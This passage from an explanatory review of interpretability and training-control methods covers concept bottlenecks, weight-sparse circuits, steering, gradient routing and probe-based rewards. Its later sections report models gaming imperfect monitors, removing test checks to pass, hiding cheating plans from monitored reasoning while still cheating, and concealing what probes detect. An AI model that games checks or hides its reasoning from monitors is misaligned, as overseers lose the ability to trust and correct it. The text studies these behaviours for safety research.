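The model's equations give some support to this worry. The residual is *h* minus the two concept parts, so adding all three gives *h* again. *Graphical Design of Interpretable Architectures* (2026) includes a diagram of the model in which the concept information is removed from *h* to find the residual and then added back. When nobody edits anything, the token scores are therefore the same as they would be without the concept module. The sum would equal *h* even if the concept values were random noise, because the residual would make up the difference.

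*Scaling Interpretable Language Models to 8 Billion Parameters* (Ismail, Nguyen and Adebayo, 2025) described an earlier version of the design with a stricter bottleneck. It had no residual, so everything had to pass through the known and discovered concepts. The team later tried leaving the residual out of Steerling-8B, but kept it because removing it weakened the model too much.

The concepts also don't explain how the transformer arrived at *h*. Suppose the model wrongly tells a tenant that she has no right to her deposit. The concept list may show that "tenant-landlord law" contributed heavily to the answer, but the error occurred in the layers below, which are as opaque as in any other model.

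Madsen and colleagues accept this and define inherent interpretability as a guarantee about particular questions, such as how much a concept adds to a token's score. They explicitly don't claim that people can understand the whole model. They also separate what a concept does from what it means. With leakage, the calculation can correctly predict the effect of changing a concept's value even though the concept's name describes only part of the information that value carries.

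The concepts account for most of each score, which is Guide Labs' best reply to the objection that they are decorative. In the finished base model, the known and discovered concepts together make up 87.6% of the total, counting the size of each contribution and ignoring its sign. Guide Labs also removed the residual from the trained model and found only a small effect on several benchmarks. If the concept values were noise and the residual determined the answer, removing it would have ruined the model's performance.

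This shows that the concepts affect the output, but the 87.6% is less impressive than it sounds. If the known concepts add 10 to a score, the discovered ones subtract 9 and the residual adds 1, the concepts' share is 95% by this measure, although the residual supplies half of the final score of 2. The measure also combines known and discovered concepts, and only the known ones had names before training. Guide Labs names the discovered ones afterwards by looking at the tokens they make more likely, although the design was supposed to make explanation after training unnecessary. Some of the discovered concepts are quite clear, such as one for British spelling and another for broken Unicode characters.

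The directions of the 101,196 discovered concepts also overlap far more than they would if they could use all 4,096 dimensions, because the team built them all from the same 256 underlying directions to keep the model small. The concept module has about 135,000 directions in 4,096 dimensions, so it still has superposition, but in a form people can inspect. Madsen and colleagues write that the module avoids superposition because each concept has its own direction, but those directions overlap. An engineer can calculate which other concepts overlap with "publishing", but she can't change *h* along its direction without affecting them.

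Researchers outside the company have begun to use the model. *Comparing Explanations is Not Enough, Explain the Change* (2026) used its concepts to study why examples in a prompt made the model more overconfident about medical questions, such as what illness causes a headache and tiredness. The largest changes were in concepts for procedures and general reasoning, not medical ones. This is a plausible and useful lead, but the analysis relies on the concept contributions without testing them.

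Basu and colleagues came closer to a test. They overrode the concepts relevant to each hazard, which is exactly the kind of edit that the sum should allow, but this did no better than a random override. The result is less damning because they used the version available in March 2026, which hadn't been trained to follow instructions. The library may also have lacked concepts that some of the cases needed, since they describe all 33,732 concepts as medical but Guide Labs puts only about 2,700 in that category. Even so, the edits changed many answers, so the concept values clearly have an effect, though not the one a doctor would expect from their names.

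## Networks with few connections

Steerling-8B's named concepts leave the layers below them opaque. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI tried to make such layers readable without naming concepts in advance. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), they trained small language models in which nearly all the weights are zero. A neuron in an ordinary network connects to thousands of others. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) describes the aim as a network with many more neurons, each with only a few dozen connections.

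### Training with most weights at zero

The models have roughly the architecture of GPT-2 and were trained on Python code written by larger models. Each training step adjusts every weight slightly, as usual, then sets all but the largest weights in each matrix, by absolute value, to zero. A weight set to zero is still adjusted at the next step, and it stays nonzero if it is then among the largest. Training starts with every weight in use, and the number allowed to be nonzero falls over the first half of the run. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 remains nonzero. A milder rule keeps about a quarter of the activations at each point in the network.

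The layers of a transformer communicate through a list of numbers at each position in the text, called the residual stream. Each layer reads from the list and adds its results to it. An ordinary neuron can read every number on the list, so it can use a concept that is spread over hundreds of them. A neuron with only a handful of connections can't, so training favors keeping the concept in one or two numbers, which discourages superposition.

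Making a model of a given size sparser shrinks its circuits but also makes it less capable. Gao and colleagues found that widening the model while keeping the number of nonzero weights the same could both shrink the circuits and make the model more capable.

### Cutting out a circuit

To measure readability, the team wrote 20 simple tasks in which the model chooses between two continuations of some Python code. In one, it must work out from earlier lines whether a variable holds a set or a string, and so whether `.add` or `+=` should come next. The team then looked for the smallest circuit that could do each task. A circuit's nodes are neurons, channels inside attention heads, and points where a layer reads or writes one number in the residual stream. Its edges are the nonzero weights between nodes.

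Pruning gives every node a switch. A node that is switched off always outputs its average activation over the training data, which is called mean ablation. A second round of training keeps the weights fixed and adjusts the switches to reduce both the loss on the task and the number of nodes left on. The team generally kept the smallest circuit that reached a loss of 0.15, which corresponds to a probability of about 86% for the right answer, since e^−0.15 ≈ 0.86.

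Gao and colleagues compared a sparse model with a dense one that predicted ordinary code equally well. The sparse model's circuits were about 16 times smaller on average. In the reverse test, they removed the circuit and kept everything else, and the sparse model did very badly on the task. OpenAI therefore calls the circuits sufficient and necessary.

### Two circuits, step by step

The circuit that closes strings has 12 nodes and 9 edges. Suppose the code so far is `print('hello`, and the model must choose between `')` and `")`. In the first layer, one neuron responds to either kind of opening quote, while another is positive for a double quote and negative for a single one.

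At each position, an attention head compares a query with a key from every earlier position, then copies in a weighted average of the values at those positions, with the most weight on the best matches. In this circuit, the query is practically constant, the key comes from the "any quote" neuron and the value comes from the "which quote" neuron. The head therefore puts most of its weight on the opening quote and little on "hello". It copies a negative number to the end of the text, which makes `')` more likely.

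The two neurons and the head's two channels have 41 connections to the rest of the network, and this circuit uses nine of them. The task doesn't show what the other 32 are for. Only some of the circuit's nodes keep the same meaning across all the training text.

Another task is to decide whether to end a list with `]` or, if it is inside another list, with `]]`. The team reduced this circuit to 7 nodes and 4 edges. One channel of an attention head responds to opening brackets. The head's query is close to zero, so it gives every earlier position equal weight and returns the average. This average is the proportion of tokens so far that are opening brackets, which the model uses as a proxy for how deeply the list is nested. A later head checks whether the average is above a threshold and, if so, favours `]]`.

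This description suggests how to make the model fail. Two opening brackets are a proportion of 0.10 among 20 tokens but only 0.02 among 100, which is less than the proportion for a single bracket in a short flat list. A long nested list should therefore get `]` by mistake, and a flat list should get `]]` if it follows a comment full of unmatched opening brackets. Gao and colleagues tested both cases, and the model made both mistakes. Long lists also caused errors in the complete, unpruned model and in dense models of similar ability. This is the most convincing result in the paper, because the explanation correctly predicted errors on inputs unlike those used to find it.

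The team chose circuits that looked simple, and interpreting each one still took a researcher about a day. The team also tidied the bracket circuit by hand, removing parts that seemed to duplicate others and rescaling the rest. The removed parts have 1,217 connections. The team only partly explained a third circuit, which handles the task about sets and strings. In that circuit, one attention head copies the variable's name to the place where the code defines it, and another later uses the name to look up the type.

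### What sparsity costs

Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as dense models of the same ability. This is partly because graphics processors are fastest at multiplying solid blocks of numbers. Nvidia's H100 chip can do about 989 trillion operations a second on the circuits built for this, but only about 60 trillion on its other circuits. Because the nonzero weights in a sparse model are scattered, a program has to either multiply all the zeros as well or use the slower circuits. Training also wastes computation on neurons that never become active.

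Gao and colleagues expect better software to narrow the gap, but they say these models can't match the efficiency of dense ones and are unlikely ever to reach the frontier. They also had trouble keeping circuits small in models with more than tens of millions of nonzero weights. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey from November 2026, still lists both problems.

The team therefore tried using a sparse model to explain an existing dense one. They trained the sparse model together with "bridges", which translate the dense model's activations into the sparse model's and back before each attention layer and each layer of neurons. A computation can then start in one model and switch to the other through a bridge, and training pushes the result towards the dense model's usual output.

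In one experiment, the dense model read a string that opened with a double quote. Gao and colleagues changed the number that represents the quote type in the sparse model, then used a bridge to make the corresponding change in the dense model. The dense model became much more likely to close the string with a single quote. A similar edit, meant to make `return True` look like `while True`, had a weaker effect. Both models had only four layers. The researchers call these results preliminary and suggest that bridging a large model only on a narrow kind of text, such as text involving deception, might be practical.

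### A circuit for a nonsense task

In February 2026, a researcher outside OpenAI repeated the main experiment with models trained on simple English stories. The tasks were to choose "he" or "she" to match a name, to choose "him" or "her" to refer back to the first of two people, and to end a sentence with a question mark or a full stop. On both pronoun tasks, the sparse models had smaller circuits than the dense model at the same loss. On the punctuation task, only two of the sparse models had smaller circuits, and the difference was smaller. The circuits also looked interpretable.

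The researcher then tried pruning for a nonsensical task, in which the right answer after a phrase such as "when Leo went home," was "is" for a male name and "when" for a female one. Pruning found a circuit of about 30 nodes that was right more than 95% of the time. The ordinary version of the task needed about 10 nodes for a similar loss, so the method finds real abilities more easily than invented ones. But a 30-node circuit is still very small, and someone who saw only the circuit would conclude that the model had learned this strange rule.

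Some nodes also behaved differently before and after pruning. One was positive on male names in the full model and negative on female names in the circuit. Another seemed to detect questions in the circuit, but in the full model its activation at the end of a sentence didn't show whether the sentence was a question. One attention head attended to the person's name in the full model but spread its attention evenly over every word in the circuit. This worked only because the remaining nodes responded to almost nothing except names.

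The last test used sentences such as "when Rita was at the store, Leo urged", which should continue with "her". If the two people are always of opposite sex, a model can choose the pronoun that matches the first name or the one that doesn't match the second. Only the first rule works when both people are of the same sex. The full model answered correctly about 89% of the time when the sexes differed and 81% when they were the same, so it must have been using the first name. The researcher pruned it 100 times from different random starting points, using only sentences in which the sexes differed. Of the 77 circuits that reached the target loss, many scored close to zero when the sexes were the same. The pruning data, like the CoinRun agent's training data, contained no examples that separated the right rule from the wrong one.

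Part of the trouble comes from how a model rescales its activations to a standard size before it scores the possible next tokens. Pruning makes the activations smaller, so rescaling enlarges whatever is left, and a few nodes can appear to have the effect of many. When the researcher kept the scale at its original values, the circuits became much larger. They generalised better in the larger of two models but worse in the smaller one, so rescaling can't be the whole explanation.

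### Harder tests for circuits

Suppose one part of a network adds 5 to the score of the right answer and another subtracts 5. Switching both off leaves the score unchanged, so pruning discards both as irrelevant, even though switching off either one alone would change the score by 5. Among thousands of nodes, pruning can find many combinations that cancel out like this.

One remedy is to switch off random selections of the supposedly irrelevant parts, fully or partly, and require the output to stay the same each time. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) uses this idea to split up a network's weights. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) describes a later version of the method, which adds an adversary that searches for the selection that does the most damage.

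They applied it to a dense language model with 67 million weights, splitting most of its weight matrices into about 10,000 simple pieces. In the sentence "The princess lost her crown", the model gives "her" a probability of 0.586 after "lost". Ordinary pruning produced a circuit of six pieces that raised this to 0.895. The circuit also passed the random test, with a probability of 0.969, but the adversary reduced it to less than 0.0005. When the team also used the adversary during pruning, the circuit grew to 150 pieces and still gave "her" a probability of 0.443 when tested against the adversary.

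The six pieces were almost exactly the most influential ones in the larger circuit, and they still predicted "her" when "lady" replaced "princess", so they weren't spurious. They pushed the model towards "her" but didn't suppress the parts of the network that favour other words, and the adversary could activate those parts. A circuit this small may identify an important cause and still leave out most of the computation.

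The adversary can also be too strong. Parts that normally do nothing on a given input still have tiny stray effects, and a long enough search can add these up until even a correct circuit fails. To limit this when testing their model, Bushnaq and colleagues make the adversary choose one selection for a whole batch of texts. Their split of the model held up fairly well against 20 steps of search, but not at all against 160. They say they don't know how strict the test should be, and suggest requiring a circuit to survive the changes that people would realistically make to the model.

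The criticism concerns pruning, and the replication did not show that sparse training itself is a mistake. It also does not apply directly to OpenAI's circuits, because the replication replaced inactive nodes with zero instead of their averages. Using zero gave smaller circuits, but the researcher later suspected that averages would have been more faithful, though they would have required about 100 nodes for matching a pronoun to a name. The bracket result also still holds, since the full model made the predicted mistake on long lists.

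The claim that circuits are 16 times smaller is less certain. Both sides of the comparison used the same flawed kind of pruning, so the ratio might still be right, but someone would have to check it with a stricter test. Gao and colleagues had already warned that their circuits fail a demanding test called causal scrubbing. It replaces the activation of each irrelevant node with values from other, randomly chosen inputs, and also swaps activations that supposedly mean the same thing. They found even the first half of this test much harder to pass than mean ablation.

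Using sparse models to learn about dense ones is also difficult because researchers need a way to tell whether two models share a circuit. Sheng and Fu (2026), in *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, trained dense and sparse versions of a model to choose the next step in simple logical proofs. The ten top-scoring attention heads in the dense circuit overlapped heavily with those in the sparse one. But many heads had tied scores, and the overlap fell sharply when they broke the ties at random. Comparing groups of connections instead gave a low overlap, sometimes close to chance.

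### Describing one weight at a time

Researchers can also avoid the problems of pruning by not choosing a task. In July 2026, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim, in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, tested whether they could briefly describe when a single weight matters across text representative of all the model's training data. They set the weight to zero, recorded where the model's predictions changed most, and showed those passages to a language model, which wrote up to 100 candidate descriptions as small Python functions, such as one that detects the words "import" and "from".

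Each description was tested by comparing two partial repairs. Suppose removing a weight everywhere raises the model's loss by 0.0010. Restoring the weight only at the words in the description, "import" and "from", reduces the rise to 0.0001, a recovery of 90%. Restoring it everywhere except at those words reduces the rise to 0.0009, a recovery of 10%. The score is the smaller of the first recovery and one minus the second, here 90%. To pass, a description must score at least 75% and apply to no more than half of the text. The second condition rules out the description "always".

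Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim then repeated the test on ten samples of text that the language model hadn't seen. They found reliable descriptions for 15% of the nonzero weights they sampled in OpenAI's sparse model, 9.6% in a sparse model from the replication, 1.5% in the replication's dense model and 0.4% in Pythia-70m, an ordinary small language model. In the earlier test, which used a single new sample, the figures for the two dense models were 9% and 5%, so most of their apparent successes were luck. The sparse models had higher percentages than the dense ones whichever language model wrote the descriptions, although the percentages varied by up to about 30 points.

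In one neuron that responds to numbers, different weights mattered for numbers with one, two or three digits, which the label "detects numbers" would not show. The study explains when a weight matters better than it explains what the weight then contributes. Its descriptions also rarely cover more than two or three neighbouring tokens, so they would miss a weight whose role depends on whether the current token is inside an open string. Some of the remaining 85% of weights in OpenAI's model may have simple roles that the method can't express.

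### Cheaper routes to sparsity

Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, start with a trained dense model instead of training a sparse one from scratch. They approximate each weight matrix *W* as a product *AB*, where *A* and *B* both contain many zeros. Each column of *A* and the matching row of *B* form a unit that reads from a few places and writes to a few others.

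They did this to all 48 attention and neuron matrices in GPT-2 Small, then trained the remaining nonzero weights a little further. The resulting model had a loss of 3.44, against 3.45 for one trained to be sparse from the start with the same number of nonzero weights, and the process used 20.6 million tokens of text instead of 2.9 billion. The method also worked on single matrices in Qwen3.5-27B, a far larger model than any trained with Gao and colleagues' method in these studies. However, it removed only about 68% of the weights in GPT-2 Small, whereas about 99.9% of the weights in OpenAI's sparsest models are zero. The team judged its circuits mainly by mean ablation, so the circuits may have the same faults as those in the replication.

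Retraining an existing model can also change the circuits that researchers wanted to explain. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) describes training finished models further so that their attention layers use fewer connections but perform as well as before. In GPT-2, the important attention heads before and after this training overlapped more than chance would predict, but only to a limited extent. The paper presents this reorganisation as intended. It isn't a drawback for someone who wants to understand the new model, but the new model's circuits are an unreliable guide to the old one.

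*Sparse Transformer* (Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina, 2026) leaves the weights dense and limits how many neurons can be active. Each layer of its small model, trained on children's stories, has 8,192 neurons, of which only eight can respond to any one token. Given descriptions of the neurons, a language model could predict with 87% accuracy whether they would respond to new text. The accuracy was 61% for a dense model with the same loss, and guessing gives 50%. The method also seems to require a much smaller increase in model size. From 35 models of different sizes, the team estimated that cutting the number of active neurons from 64 to 8 would require only about 2.3 times as many neurons to keep the loss the same.

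For individual predictions, such as "eat" after a sentence about a hungry boy looking for something, they found circuits with a median of 12 neurons. They tested each circuit by setting all other neurons to zero at once and didn't use an adversary, so these circuits may omit as much as the six pieces that predicted "her" did.

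## Controlling what a network learns and how it answers

Few developers will train an unusual kind of network just to make it readable. Most already have an ordinary one and want to change what it does. They can change its activations while it runs or change what it learns from each example during training.

### Adding a vector to the activations

Steering usually means adding the same list of numbers to the activations of one layer at every token:

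*h*′ = *h* + *αv*

Here *h* is the activations, *v* is a direction that represents some behaviour, and *α* sets the strength. The most common way to find *v* is a difference in means. A researcher runs the model on texts that show the behaviour and texts that don't, averages the activations in each group, and subtracts the second average from the first. Suppose a layer has only two activations, which average (3, 1) in cautious answers and (1, 2) in the rest. Then *v* is (2, −1). With *α* = 0.5, steering moves activations of (1, 2) to (2, 1.5), halfway to the cautious average. The weights don't change, and the engineer can raise *α*, lower it or make it negative.

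A developer could also simply ask the model to be cautious. In *AxBench*, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) compared steering with prompting and fine-tuning on two small Gemma 2 models. They gave the steering methods up to 144 examples for each concept. A judge model scored each answer from 0 to 2 on how well it expressed the concept, how relevant it was to the request and how fluent it was. The overall score was the harmonic mean of the three, so an answer that got zero on any of them got zero overall. Prompting scored highest, followed by fine-tuning. Steering with directions from sparse autoencoders did worse than steering with a simple difference in means.

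Later methods have narrowed the gap. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, used labelled data to choose and name the autoencoder's features, and came close to the performance of LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains only a small set of added weights. *Steer Like the LLM* (2026) reports that A-PSR, which adjusts the steering strength at each token, outperformed prompting on the benchmark. However, the method made the smaller model's answers noticeably less relevant.

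Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Steering Break Your Model*, looked for damage that this benchmark misses. They ran 23 methods on the same two models and also measured knowledge, mathematics, social bias, truthfulness and resistance to jailbreaks. No steering method, on either model, expressed the concept more strongly than prompting without causing more side effects overall. The table gives some of their results for the smaller model, as changes from the unsteered model on the 0-to-2 scale. The last column shows how much of the improvement in the combined score remained when the requests were in Chinese, Korean, Italian or Spanish.

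| Method | Concept gained | Relevance lost | Fluency lost | Improvement kept in other languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt written by a language model | 0.96 | 0.11 | 0.01 | 100% |
| LoRA fine-tuning | 1.08 | 0.30 | 0.03 | 92% |
| A-PSR steering | 1.31 | 0.48 | 0.07 | 92% |
| Difference-in-means steering | 0.31 | 0.27 | 0.26 | 46% |

Steering can therefore produce a stronger effect than prompting, but A-PSR lost more than four times as much relevance as prompting did. With the simplest method, fluency fell by nearly as much as the concept score rose. Yang and colleagues' overall measure gives eleven side effects equal weight, so a developer who cares about only one might reasonably choose a different method. Steering also lowers the quality of Steerling-8B's text.

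An engineer who uses steering has to choose a strength and keep it. *FaithSteer-BENCH* (Ding, Hu and colleagues, 2026) fixed the strength of each method once and then varied the conditions. On multiple-choice questions about hallucination, one method raised the accuracy of the 7-billion-weight Llama 2 chat model from 58% to 84%, but left the 13-billion-weight version at 58%. Another method lowered the smaller model's accuracy to 28%. When the team put a role or preamble before the questions, the first method's control score on the smaller model fell from 0.78 to 0.67, compared with 0.59 without steering or a preamble. These are old models, but the method's success depended on details that its users would not control.

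### Side effects that run one way

Superposition is one likely cause of side effects, because it makes directions overlap, but it doesn't fully explain them. Overlap alone would make the effects symmetrical, since the dot product of two directions is the same in either order. Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, found that the effects are often asymmetrical. They steered three models towards about 50 behaviours each and measured the effect on 67 behaviours. Where two behaviours significantly affected each other, the effects had opposite signs in 18% to 26% of pairs. For example, steering Gemma-3-4B to be thorough made it disclose more uncertainty, but steering it to disclose uncertainty made it less thorough.

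Between a third and a half of the tested pairs showed a significant side effect. The median one moved the judge's score by 0.20 to 0.25 on a four-point scale, compared with about 0.007 for random directions. A single trade-off between elaborate and terse answers accounted for about 64% of the variation.

Engineers sometimes check that a new steering vector is safe by confirming that it doesn't point along the direction for refusing harmful requests. This check offers little reassurance, because Ong and colleagues found no positive correlation between a vector's similarity to that direction and its effect on refusals. They made better predictions by modelling how later layers transform the vector. Before any steering, they could tell whether a large side effect would strengthen or weaken a behaviour in 68% to 78% of cases. That is accurate enough to help engineers decide what to test, but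 not to replace testing.

### Why blocking one direction fails

Prompting and steering don't change a model's weights. Goodfire, a company that develops interpretability tools, wants to control what the weights learn. In *Intentionally designing the future of AI* (February 2026), Goodfire's chief scientist, Tom McGrath, complains that developers train a model, test it, adjust the data and train again, with no control over what happens in between. He proposes "intentional design", which means inspecting what a model would learn from each example and choosing what to keep.

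His example is a text in which somebody does arithmetic while talking like a pirate. A model trained on many such texts gets better at arithmetic but also starts talking like a pirate all the time. To separate these effects, Goodfire takes the gradient at the residual stream, which shows how changing the activations would change the loss. It computes the dot product of this gradient with each feature direction from a sparse autoencoder, weights the result by how active the feature is, and averages over the text. This gives a list of labelled changes, including arithmetic, pirate speech and incidental ones such as phrases beginning with "So". A person, or a language model following written principles, could then choose from the list.

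One can try to keep a model from learning pirate speech by removing its direction from the gradient. If *v* is that direction, with length 1, this replaces the gradient *g* with *g* − (*g*·*v*)*v*. McGrath says that this eventually fails because the model learns to express the concept another way.

Blocking updates to one part of a network can fail to prevent a behavior because other parts can learn it instead. Suppose two parts contribute amounts *a* and *b* to pirate speech, both starting at zero, and the total that best fits the data is 5, so the loss is (*a* + *b* − 5)². Ordinary training raises each amount to 2.5. If an engineer blocks every update to *a*, the slope for *b* is 2(*b* − 5), which is nonzero until *b* reaches 5, so training raises *b* to 5. The model then talks like a pirate as much as it would have without the block. A real network has many parts that could produce the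 speech, and later layers can learn what the engineer blocked in an earlier one. The engineer would have to block all of these parts, and nobody has a complete list of them.

Goodfire's rule is therefore not to fight backpropagation. Instead of blocking something the model would learn from the data, engineers should change the training so that the model can lower its loss without learning it permanently. McGrath argues that this is compatible with Sutton's bitter lesson, because it uses more computation in training and doesn't write human ideas into the network by hand. The company says it has algorithms that select from the list without failing in this way. In *Don't Fight Backprop*, an interview on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, McGrath explained that Goodfire has withheld some of its methods for commercial reasons and in case they prove dangerous. Outsiders can judge only the published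 methods, several of which came from other groups.

### Supplying the trait from outside

One such method, preventative steering, adds the vector for an unwanted trait during training and removes it afterwards. In the pirate example, the vector would supply the 5 instead of *a* and *b*. The loss, (*a* + *b* + 5 − 5)², would already be zero, so training would not change *a* and *b*, and removing the vector would remove the pirate speech. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes doing this with persona vectors. These are difference-in-means directions for character traits, which software finds from a description of each trait.

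In inoculation prompting, the developer does something similar with words, telling the model during training that cheating is allowed. Rewarding the model for cheating is then less likely to teach it to ignore its instructions. After training, the developer leaves the permission out.

Both methods depend on supplying the right amount. If the vector supplies only 3 of the 5, training still pushes the network to learn the other 2.

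### Sending lessons to chosen parts

Gradient routing confines the unwanted lesson to one part of the network. In *Gradient Routing*, Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024) let the whole network compute its output as usual, but attach a mask to each example when calculating the updates. The mask has a 1 for each part of the network that the example may change and a 0 for every other part. In the pirate case, an engineer could add a third part, *c*, and allow the pirate texts to change only that. Training would raise *c* to 5 while *a* and *b* stayed at zero. She would then delete *c*, along with anything the model had learned about arithmetic from those texts.

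Cloud and colleagues showed the separation with a network that compresses images of handwritten digits into 32 numbers. They chose where the network stored information about each digit by sending the training updates from digits 0 to 4 to one half of the numbers and those from 5 to 9 to the other. A second network, trained to reconstruct every digit from the second half alone, could reproduce 5 to 9 but drew nearly the same picture for all the digits from 0 to 4.

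The method can also work on examples that nobody labelled. When Cloud and colleagues sent updates for the word "California" to a single number in a language model's residual stream, that number also became associated with Oregon, Texas and Sacramento. They call this absorption, and suggest that once a part of the network has learned something useful for related text, it lowers the loss on that text too, so the other parts have less to learn. If this holds generally, it is an advantage over filtering the data, because a model trained on filtered data still learns from every example the filter missed.

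They then tried to remove dangerous biology from a model with 700 million weights by routing 20 words, such as "virus" and "vaccine". Deleting the chosen neurons raised the loss more on ordinary text (by 1.94) than on the biology texts (by 1.69). The team repaired the model with a little more training on ordinary text, then retrained it on two biology examples to see whether the knowledge would return. Afterwards, the loss was still 0.18 above its original level on biology, compared with 0.03 on ordinary text.

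In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) improved the method and used it to remove biology from a 254-million-weight model trained on Wikipedia. The method slowed the learning of general knowledge by 6%. Teaching the model biology again took 92 million tokens, as many as for a model whose training data had left out biology, medicine, chemistry and earth science. A model that had learned biology and then gone through a standard unlearning procedure needed only 13 million. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (2026) extends the design to several modules that a developer can switch on separately.

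### Using a monitor that misses things

Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026) applied the idea to specification gaming in *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*. In one small test, a model earned 1 point for answering a question such as what colour a banana is, and a mistaken reward function added 0.1 for each "actually", "exactly", "quite" or "indeed". A monitor detected all of these words except "indeed". When the team took points away for the words the monitor detected, the model learned to say "indeed" every time.

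In a larger test, the team trained Qwen3-8B to solve arithmetic puzzles in code and return a test of the solution. The monitor recognised only one way of cheating, which was to replace the test with one that always passes. Penalising this stopped it, but the model then removed a check from the test in about 26% of attempts. The team also added two sets of neurons to the model, one to keep and one to delete after training. With gradient routing, flagged answers still earned their full reward but changed only the neurons marked for deletion, so the model earned nothing extra by escaping the monitor. It cheated in up to 38% of attempts during training, but almost never after the team deleted the second set of neurons. On a version of the task that made cheating impossible, it solved about 16 percentage points more of the puzzles than it had before training. When the team deleted neurons without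 using routing, the model still cheated in about 22% of attempts. Preventative steering and inoculation prompting reduced cheating but didn't end it, and the model solved fewer puzzles.

The method can fail if useful skills end up in the neurons marked for deletion, or if the cheating that the monitor misses is too different from the cheating it catches. Ward and colleagues used simple monitors with deliberate blind spots. They haven't yet tried gradient routing during reinforcement learning with a language model as the monitor, though a developer would probably use one.

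### What halved the hallucinations

Goodfire's main published example of intentional design takes its rewards from a model's activations. In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) had Gemma-3-12B write long factual answers and used a stronger model with web search to label the claims as supported or false. They trained probes on Gemma's activations to find claims and estimate which were false. When a probe flagged a claim, Gemma had to keep it, retract it or correct it. Other probes scored the retractions and corrections, and these scores supplied most of the reward for reinforcement learning.

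Goodfire's *Understanding, Learning From, and Designing AI* reports using reinforcement learning to cut hallucinations by half. The full reduction was 58%, but most of it depended on running the model with a monitor and inserting corrections into its answers as it wrote them. The corrections themselves contributed 13 percentage points, and they made the rest of the answer more accurate, which contributed another 35. The trained model contributed the other 10 by making fewer false claims by itself, so someone who ran only the trained weights would see about a tenth fewer hallucinations. The system also generated 32 versions of each correction and used the probes to pick one. With the same monitor and inserted corrections, the untrained model reduced hallucinations by around 30%.

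The training does seem to have taught the model something and not just made it say less, since it still made about 63 claims per answer. Its score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell from 69.2 to 67.2, and its scores on other benchmarks hardly changed. Running the probes over the first 300 training steps cost about $3,800, compared with an estimated $344,000 for having the stronger model check everything.

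### Does training spoil the instrument?

Many safety researchers want to use interpretability as an independent check on a finished model. Critics of Goodfire's approach fear that training on interpretability signals will teach models to pass the check without changing their behaviour. The interviewer on The Cognitive Revolution raised an experiment in which OpenAI penalised a model whenever its written reasoning revealed a plan to cheat. The model eventually stopped writing the plan down but kept cheating. Some critics also see the slow cycle that McGrath dislikes as a safeguard, because nobody in it optimises a model's internals to look good.

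McGrath agrees that the most direct version fails. If training calculates gradients through a probe attached to the model itself, the activations can shift until the probe stops detecting anything. Prasad and colleagues instead ran the reward probes on a frozen copy of the original model, which read the text written by the model in training. Changes to the activations of the model in training could then raise the reward only by changing its text. The probes still worked on the trained model, even though training had optimised against some of them. McGrath also cites work by the research group FAR AI, which found that some set-ups do lead models to hide what a probe is meant to detect, and that the quality of the probe matters.

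A frozen copy protects the activations from direct pressure, but the model could still learn to write false text that the copy misclassifies as true. Prasad and colleagues could largely rule this out because they could check claims by web search. A search can't show whether a model is hiding a goal, so the experiment is weak evidence about deception, which worries the critics most. Goodfire's founders concede much of this. McGrath said that developers should not yet use these methods to train frontier models, and Dan Balsam, the chief technology officer, would not recommend using them now to make a model less deceptive.

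McGrath suggests training with lightweight interpretability tools and testing with different, more thorough ones. He acknowledges that this may not be enough if all the tools rely on the same assumption about how networks represent concepts, because a model that goes undetected by one might go undetected by the others.

An auditing game could show who is right, and McGrath regards serious auditing games as a condition for using the methods on frontier models. Experimenters would plant the same hidden flaw in many copies of a model, then train half with interpretability signals and half without until both groups did equally well on ordinary tests. Investigators who didn't know how each copy was trained would then look for the flaw with tools that had played no part in training. Since the experimenters planted the flaw, they could check which copies still had it. If investigators missed it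 more often in copies trained on interpretability signals, the critics would be right. If they found it just as often, even after much longer training and when hiding the flaw was easier than losing it, Goodfire would have a strong case.

### A lower rate and a rule

Even training that works perfectly in tests changes only how often a model does something. Ward and colleagues trained Qwen3-32B on records of coding agents. Half the records contained cheating, and only a fifth of the cheating was labelled. When a prompt told the model to cheat, it did so on none of 99 new tasks, while a model trained only on honest records cheated on about 30%. By the 3/*n* rule, no failures in 99 trials is compatible with a failure rate of up to about 3%. Ward and colleagues also point out that refusing an instruction isn't always desirable.

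Engineers can be sure that they have deleted certain neurons or added a steering vector at every token, but neither method guarantees how the network will answer. The warehouse company could use these methods to make its robot slow down near people more often. If the robot must never exceed walking pace, whatever the camera shows, the company needs either a proof that covers every input or a few lines of ordinary code that cap the speed after the network has chosen it.

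## Learned programs in place of networks

An engineer can write a speed cap by hand in a few lines of code that anyone who knows the language can read. Juliano (2019), in *Position Paper*, wanted machine learning itself to produce code like that, an idea he called transparent machine learning. The learned model would be a program in a common language, clear enough for an engineer of reasonable skill to understand and change. Explanations of a network can be wrong, but such a program would need no separate explanation because its source code is the model.

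Juliano had no algorithm for learning such programs, and he expected the first results to be ugly. In his mock-up of an early learned program, the functions are named with random strings of characters, and one takes nine unnamed numbers. He wrote that incomprehensible source code would be just another opaque model. The Singapore Consensus later included the similar idea of moving what a network has learned into code that people can verify.

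Researchers have since tried restricting a network so that it converts exactly into a program, extracting a program from a trained network, and asking a language model to write the program.

### A language shaped like a transformer

Converting a transformer into code requires a language whose operations match what a transformer does. Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav designed one called RASP in *Thinking Like Transformers* (2021). RASP operations work on a whole sequence at once. `tokens` is the input, and `indices` numbers its positions from 0. `select` checks every pair of positions and records which ones meet a condition, and `aggregate` then copies or averages the values at the selected positions. Together, these two operations correspond to an attention head, while arithmetic at a single position corresponds to a layer of neurons.

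This program reverses a word:

```
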